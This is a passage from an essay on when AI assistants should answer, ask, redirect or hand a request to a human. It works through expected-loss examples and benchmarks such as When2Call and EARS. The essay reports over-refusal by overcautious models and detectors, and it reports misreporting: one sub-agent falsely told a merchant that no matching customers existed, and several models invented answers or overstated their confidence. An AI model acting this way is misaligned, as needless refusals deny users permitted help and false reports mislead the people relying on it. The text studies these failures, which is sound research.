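If the assistant can only answer, redirect or hand over, *p* affects the choice only when *q* is below 0.375. In that range, the assistant should answer if *p* is high enough. The required value is 0.70 when *q* is 0, as in Chow's rule, and rises to 0.825 when *q* is 0.2. When *q* is between 0.375 and about 0.55, handing over has the lowest expected loss, even if the draft is certainly correct. When *q* is higher than that, redirecting has the lowest expected loss, however good the draft is.

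Another dealer would set different penalties and get different boundaries. The same pattern appears whenever the penalty for answering an out-of-scope question is higher than the penalty for a handover, and the penalty for a correct redirection is lower.

### Matching the response to the cause

A question or a search is worthwhile only if it can change *p* or *q* enough to lower the expected loss by more than it adds. Asking for the model year adds a loss of 1 and lowers the expected loss from a wrong answer by 2.9. For the script, even a search that made the code certain to work would lower the expected loss by only 0.005.

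A question can also settle doubt about scope. Suppose the dealer allows help with loans only for its own cars, and a customer asks for a loan-repayment spreadsheet without mentioning what the loan is for. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.5, the expected loss is 4.1 for answering, 3.3 for redirecting and 3 for handing over. The assistant could also ask whether the loan is for one of the dealer's cars. If both replies are equally likely, and a "yes" lowers *q* to 0.05 while a "no" raises it to 0.95, the assistant should answer after a "yes" and redirect after a "no". The average loss, including the loss from asking, is 1.6. If the doubt came from vague wording in the dealer's instructions, the assistant would have to ask the dealer instead.

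*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method for choosing questions. The agent picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the trouble of asking. The best question may not be about the detail the agent is least sure of. For example, an assistant asked what tyre pressure a customer's car needs may have no idea what colour the car is, but the colour doesn't affect the answer.

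These considerations lead to the following responses:

| Situation | Sign of it | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Different readings of the request lead to different answers | Ask the user which one they mean | Answer each reading separately, or hand over |
| Missing knowledge | The request is clear but *p* is low | Search | Hand over, or admit that the answer is unknown |
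| Missing tool | No connected tool can do the task | Tell the user, and pass the request to a person or system that can do it | Tell the user how to do it themselves |
| Request outside the remit | *q* is high, whatever *p* is | Redirect the user | Repeat the limit, without searching for a better answer |
| Doubt about the remit | *q* is neither high nor low | Ask the user about the request's purpose if that would settle it; otherwise ask the operator | Hand over, and record the case so that the operator can clarify the rule |

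Each row needs a reliable signal. The row for missing knowledge may be the hardest to apply, because many models tested on UA-Bench rarely recognised their own limits.

If a request is out of scope on every reading, the assistant should redirect the user before asking questions or searching. If it is in scope on one reading but not on another, the assistant has to resolve the ambiguity first. For example, a customer who asks a car dealership's assistant for "a quote" may want the price of a car or a line of poetry for a birthday card.

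### Calling a tool, asking or admitting inability

Language models have often chosen the wrong response even when the cause was simple. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) gave models questions that require a tool, such as a database lookup, and in most cases descriptions of one or more tools. The model could call a tool, ask a follow-up question, admit that it couldn't answer, or answer directly. A direct answer was always wrong because the model would have had to invent live or private information.

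Of the test's 3,652 questions, 1,295 came with a suitable tool and all the necessary details, 1,062 lacked a required detail, and 1,295 could not be answered with any available tool. Many of the mismatches between questions and tools are subtle. In one example, a model with access to a database of student records is asked about a student's grades, which are not in that database.

The model had no tools for 258 questions, yet Llama 3.1 8B preferred to call one for 67% of them and Qwen 2.5 72B for 23%. Even when they didn't call a tool, Qwen models very rarely chose to admit inability, and instead answered directly or asked for more information. Such requests would have sent users looking for details that could not help.

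GPT-4o avoided calling irrelevant tools in 83.8% of cases on an older benchmark, which did not check what the model did instead. On When2Call, its average F1 across the different types of response was only 61.3. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. But the contrast shows why a test of refusal should also record what the model does instead of answering.

Ross and colleagues also found that training can make a model too cautious. Adding When2Call examples to the ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model raised its F1 from 29.7 to 48.1, but lowered its accuracy on questions that needed a tool from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses worked better, with an F1 of 51.0 and an accuracy of 54.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training on pairs raised F1 from 31.9 to 52.4 without reducing accuracy on ordinary tool calls.

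When2Call tests whether a model recognizes that it lacks the tool a request needs, not whether the request is within the scope the operator set. In an example from Ross and colleagues, a customer-service model has no weather tool, so it should admit that it can't give tomorrow's forecast. If the operator later connected a weather tool to estimate delivery delays, the model could give forecasts to anyone who asked, but the operator might not want it to.

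### Giving the reason to another agent

In some systems, a refusal goes first to another program. Shopify, an e-commerce company, runs an assistant for merchants in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller, specialised models called sub-agents. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two of these sub-agents to return one of four reasons and a short explanation whenever they could not carry out a request. The coordinator could then ask the merchant a question, try another sub-agent or explain the limit.

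The examples below come from the sub-agent that builds lists of customers.

| Reason | Merchant's request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale | Searched for people who had viewed products tagged "wholesale" | The assistant asked what would indicate wholesale interest |
| Insufficient input | Buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | Searched for misspelled product tags | The assistant asked which products the merchant meant |
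| Missing capability | Men aged 30 to 50 | Searched for customer tags such as "male" | The assistant explained that it had no filters for gender or age, and offered others |
| Misrouting | People who visited several times but never bought anything | Ignored the condition about repeated visits | The coordinator sent the request to another sub-agent |

Before training, the assistant told the merchant that there were no male customers between 30 and 50, though it had no way of finding out. A merchant who believed this might have dropped a marketing campaign.

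The "missing capability" in this example also reflects a rule, because Shopify leaves out the gender and age filters for privacy and compliance reasons. An operator can enforce part of an assistant's remit by not connecting the tools it would need to go outside it. Lin and colleagues call a related approach capability gating, in which a system grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible actions according to risk. They point out that a coarse but reliable limit can prevent the worst harm even when the agent's confidence is inaccurate. A car dealer could give its assistant no way to agree a price, but it could not so easily remove the assistant's ability to write Python.

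The share of requests that the sub-agents handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, where about 24% of requests required abstention. The other sub-agent answers questions about a shop's performance. It needed to abstain on fewer than 2% of requests, and its answers did not improve.

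The test somewhat favoured the trained version. Of its 4,000 requests, 476 called for abstention, and the original sub-agents had never learned to give any of the four reasons for abstaining. Learning to do so could therefore raise the score by up to 11.9 points, and the actual gain was 10.4. Outside experts' ratings of the whole assistant are better evidence that merchants benefited. On 2,000 requests from June 2026, the experts judged 84% of the new system's responses successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. They agreed with 93% of the sub-agents' abstentions, but found that the sub-agents had failed to abstain in 30% of the cases where they should have.

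Xie and colleagues did not test sub-agents that abstain without giving a reason, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. Some of the categories are also hard to tell apart. When GPT-5 labelled examples that people had already classified, it recognised 87.6% of the missing capabilities but only 45.5% of the ambiguous queries, which models often confused with insufficient input. That mistake does little harm, since both call for asking the merchant a question. Mistaking insufficient input for a missing capability is worse, because the merchant would give up on a request that the assistant could have completed.

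### When a human should take over

Handing a request to a human helps only if the human is likely to do better. Methods for "learning to defer" build this condition into training. Lin and colleagues explain that the system should defer when its expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

Suppose the dealer's assistant has a 0.6 chance of being right about two questions, both certainly within its remit. With a cost of 10 for an error, answering either one has an expected cost of 4. The first question is about a discontinued part, and the salesperson on duty has only a 0.65 chance of being right. Deferring costs 3 for the handover and 3.5 for the salesperson's likely errors, or 6.5 in total. The second question is about a warranty, which the salesperson gets right 98% of the time, so deferring costs 3.2. The assistant should hand over only the warranty question,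 although its confidence is the same for both. (The flat handover cost of 3 in the earlier example assumed that the human always gets the answer right.)

Training a system to follow this rule is difficult. Lin and colleagues cite Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who showed that common confidence-based training methods may not find the best rule even with unlimited data, and who addressed this by adding "defer" as an extra class the system can predict.

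The human also has to take over early enough. An agent may take many steps, some of them irreversible, and two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different actions. Suppose an assistant is rescheduling a car service and is unsure which day the customer wants. Asking before it cancels the old appointment can prevent the problem, but asking after it has cancelled and another customer has taken the slot is too late. Lin and colleagues therefore favour estimating how much each possible intervention would improve the outcome, and intervening when the improvement is large enough to justify it. A threshold on risk gives the same decisions only if higher risk always means intervening helps more.

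An agent's stated confidence can be a poor guide to when it should ask for help. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B answer 300 questions that required several searches, and asked it at every step how likely its final answer was to be correct. At the first step, its average estimate was 17 percentage points below the actual success rate. At the sixth and last step, it was 32 points above. If such an agent asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold, it would ask too often at the start and too rarely near the end.

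The stated estimates separated successful from unsuccessful runs with an AUROC of 0.591, only slightly better than the 0.562 of a simple baseline that used only the step number. The tested model dates from 2024 and only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step, so the size of the late error is uncertain. But across experiments with four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did.

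A handover is also a waste if the human would have to refuse as well. τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Under its policies, the agent is to transfer a customer to a human only when the agent's actions cannot handle the request, and to deny requests that the policy forbids. If a passenger wants to change a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, the agent should refuse. A human colleague would have to apply the same policy, so a transfer would only delay the refusal.

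This rule fits the distinction between a missing tool and a request the operator has ruled out. But τ-bench scores an agent mainly by the final state of the database, and a correct refusal and an unnecessary transfer can both leave the database unchanged. The score may therefore not show whether the agent chose the right response.

### Leaving the operating domain of an automated car

Engineers who work on automated driving already treat an assigned domain as separate from confidence. SAE International's J3016 standard defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions it is designed to work in, such as types of road, weather and times of day. At Level 3 of the standard's automation scale, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it, while at Level 4 the system must be able to bring the car to a safe state by itself.

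UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, turns this into a procedure for automated lane-keeping systems. These may drive the car only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. When such a road is about to end, the system must ask the driver to take over while there is still time to stop the car if the driver does nothing. It must also ask as soon as it detects an unexpected event that requires the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a controlled stop, usually no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

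The system has to request a handover at the end of the road however well it is driving, even if its cameras have a perfect view and its steering is faultless.

The regulation also prescribes what happens if nobody takes over, which chatbot designers can easily overlook. If a customer's request needs a human and the dealership is closed, the assistant should take a message or suggest a time to call rather than give the doubtful answer.

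The comparison between automated cars and AI assistants has limits. A car can check the type of road against a map and its sensors, but an assistant has to judge whether making a spreadsheet counts as help with buying a car. A moving car also has few alternatives to handing control to the driver, so it requests a handover both when a system fails and when it leaves its operating domain, mainly with different timing. An assistant can search, ask a question or redirect the user, so it benefits more from knowing whether the problem is low confidence or an out-of-scope request.

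### The developers' own rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists different remedies for different failures. A model may misunderstand a task, for instance by deleting all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. A model may also understand the task but make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The remedies for such mistakes include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

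The operator's limits come from a separate part of the document, which sets an order of authority. Instructions from an application's developer override those from its users, and OpenAI's own rules override both. The order depends on who gave an instruction, so a model has no more right to ignore the operator when it is more confident in its answer. If a model cannot carry out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so and then do whatever part of the task it can.

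Later rules for agents extend the idea of scope to actions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update compared an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only within an explicit or implicit agreement with the user about permitted actions, subgoals and costs. In August 2026, the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

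There is little public evidence on how well models follow the rules for agents. The tests OpenAI has released of compliance with the Model Spec cover only text-based interactions, and the company measures behaviour in agentic settings internally.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules for the company's Claude models, except where errors would have severe consequences, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A ban on agreeing prices would fit these criteria well, since customers have an incentive to talk a dealer's assistant into a discount. Whether to help with a loan spreadsheet seems better left to judgement.

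Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should generally lean towards helping when it is unclear whether a task is in scope because the operator's instructions neither cover nor exclude it. The help should stay within the spirit of those instructions. For example, if a user asks a general coding question of an assistant deployed to support a particular software product, Claude can typically answer, because the operator would probably approve.

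In the numerical example, this default amounts to a lower penalty for answering outside the remit. If the penalty were 2 instead of 8, answering the request for a loan spreadsheet would carry an expected penalty of about 1.1, less than that of asking a question first. The default suits a software company better than a car dealer, which gains nothing from a Python script and may be embarrassed by it. An operator who cares about such cases should exclude them explicitly.

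### Over-refusal and too many handovers

A detector of out-of-scope requests can do more harm than good if such requests are rare. Suppose the dealer's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are out of scope, and would answer all the others correctly. Answering everything costs 20 × 8 = 160. A detector that catches 95% of the out-of-scope requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others would redirect 19 customers correctly and 49 wrongly. Including the one out-of-scope request it misses, the total cost is about 312, nearly twice the cost of answering everything.

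The detector would reduce the total cost only if it wrongly flagged less than about 2.4% of legitimate requests. The classifier in *SCOPE*, which wrongly rejected 18% of banking requests, would be far too cautious here. But if 240 of the 1,000 requests were out of scope, the detector with a 5% error rate would cut the cost from 1,920 to 438. An operator therefore has to know how common out-of-scope requests are before setting a threshold. The contrast between Shopify's two sub-agents suggests that different parts of one system may need different thresholds.

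Askell and Carlsmith also write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and explicitly reject a habit of refusing whenever there is doubt. Operators may still prefer caution, because an embarrassing answer can end up in the news, while a customer who gets a needless refusal usually just leaves. An operator that records only bad answers will underestimate the harm done by needless refusals. It could correct this by having someone regularly check a sample of refused requests.

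Each handover becomes more costly when staff receive more than they can handle. Suppose the dealer's staff can deal with 50 requests a day and the assistant sends them 120. Customers wait longer, and the cost of a handover might rise from 3 to 5. The assistant should then answer requests that are clearly inside the remit whenever *p* is at least 0.5, instead of 0.7. If it kept the 0.7 threshold, which was chosen when staff were free, it would keep adding to the queue.

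The quality of the handover also matters. Lin and colleagues cite research on several failures in safety-critical systems, where outdated data, unclear handovers to humans and slow coordination contributed more than model errors. A salesperson who receives only "customer needs help" has to start again. The assistant can prevent this by passing on the request, the reason for the handover and any search results.

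### Confidential reasons

Giving the user an accurate reason can conflict with an operator's wish for secrecy. Suppose a car dealer plans to announce a discount on one model next week and instructs its assistant not to discuss that model's price until then. Giving the full reason would reveal the discount, while claiming not to know the price would mislead the customer, who may waste time looking for a price that is about to change. The assistant could instead say truthfully that it can't discuss the price and refer the customer to the sales desk.

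Both developers allow for this kind of answer. OpenAI instructs its models to be explicit about what they cannot do, with an exception for privileged information. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution told Claude to let users know what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. An operator can therefore keep the reason secret but should not leave the user thinking that no help exists.

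Even an unexplained refusal can reveal information. If the assistant discusses the price of every car except one, customers may guess that a change is coming. The dealer could hide this by having the assistant refuse all price questions for a week, but it would then turn away many customers with ordinary questions.

In a system with several agents, the reason for a refusal can stay internal. A sub-agent can give the coordinator the exact rule that blocked a request, and the coordinator can tell the user only that the request is outside what the assistant handles. The coordinator needs instructions on which reasons it may share. The operator also needs a record of the original reason, because a vague refusal doesn't show whether the assistant applied the rule correctly.
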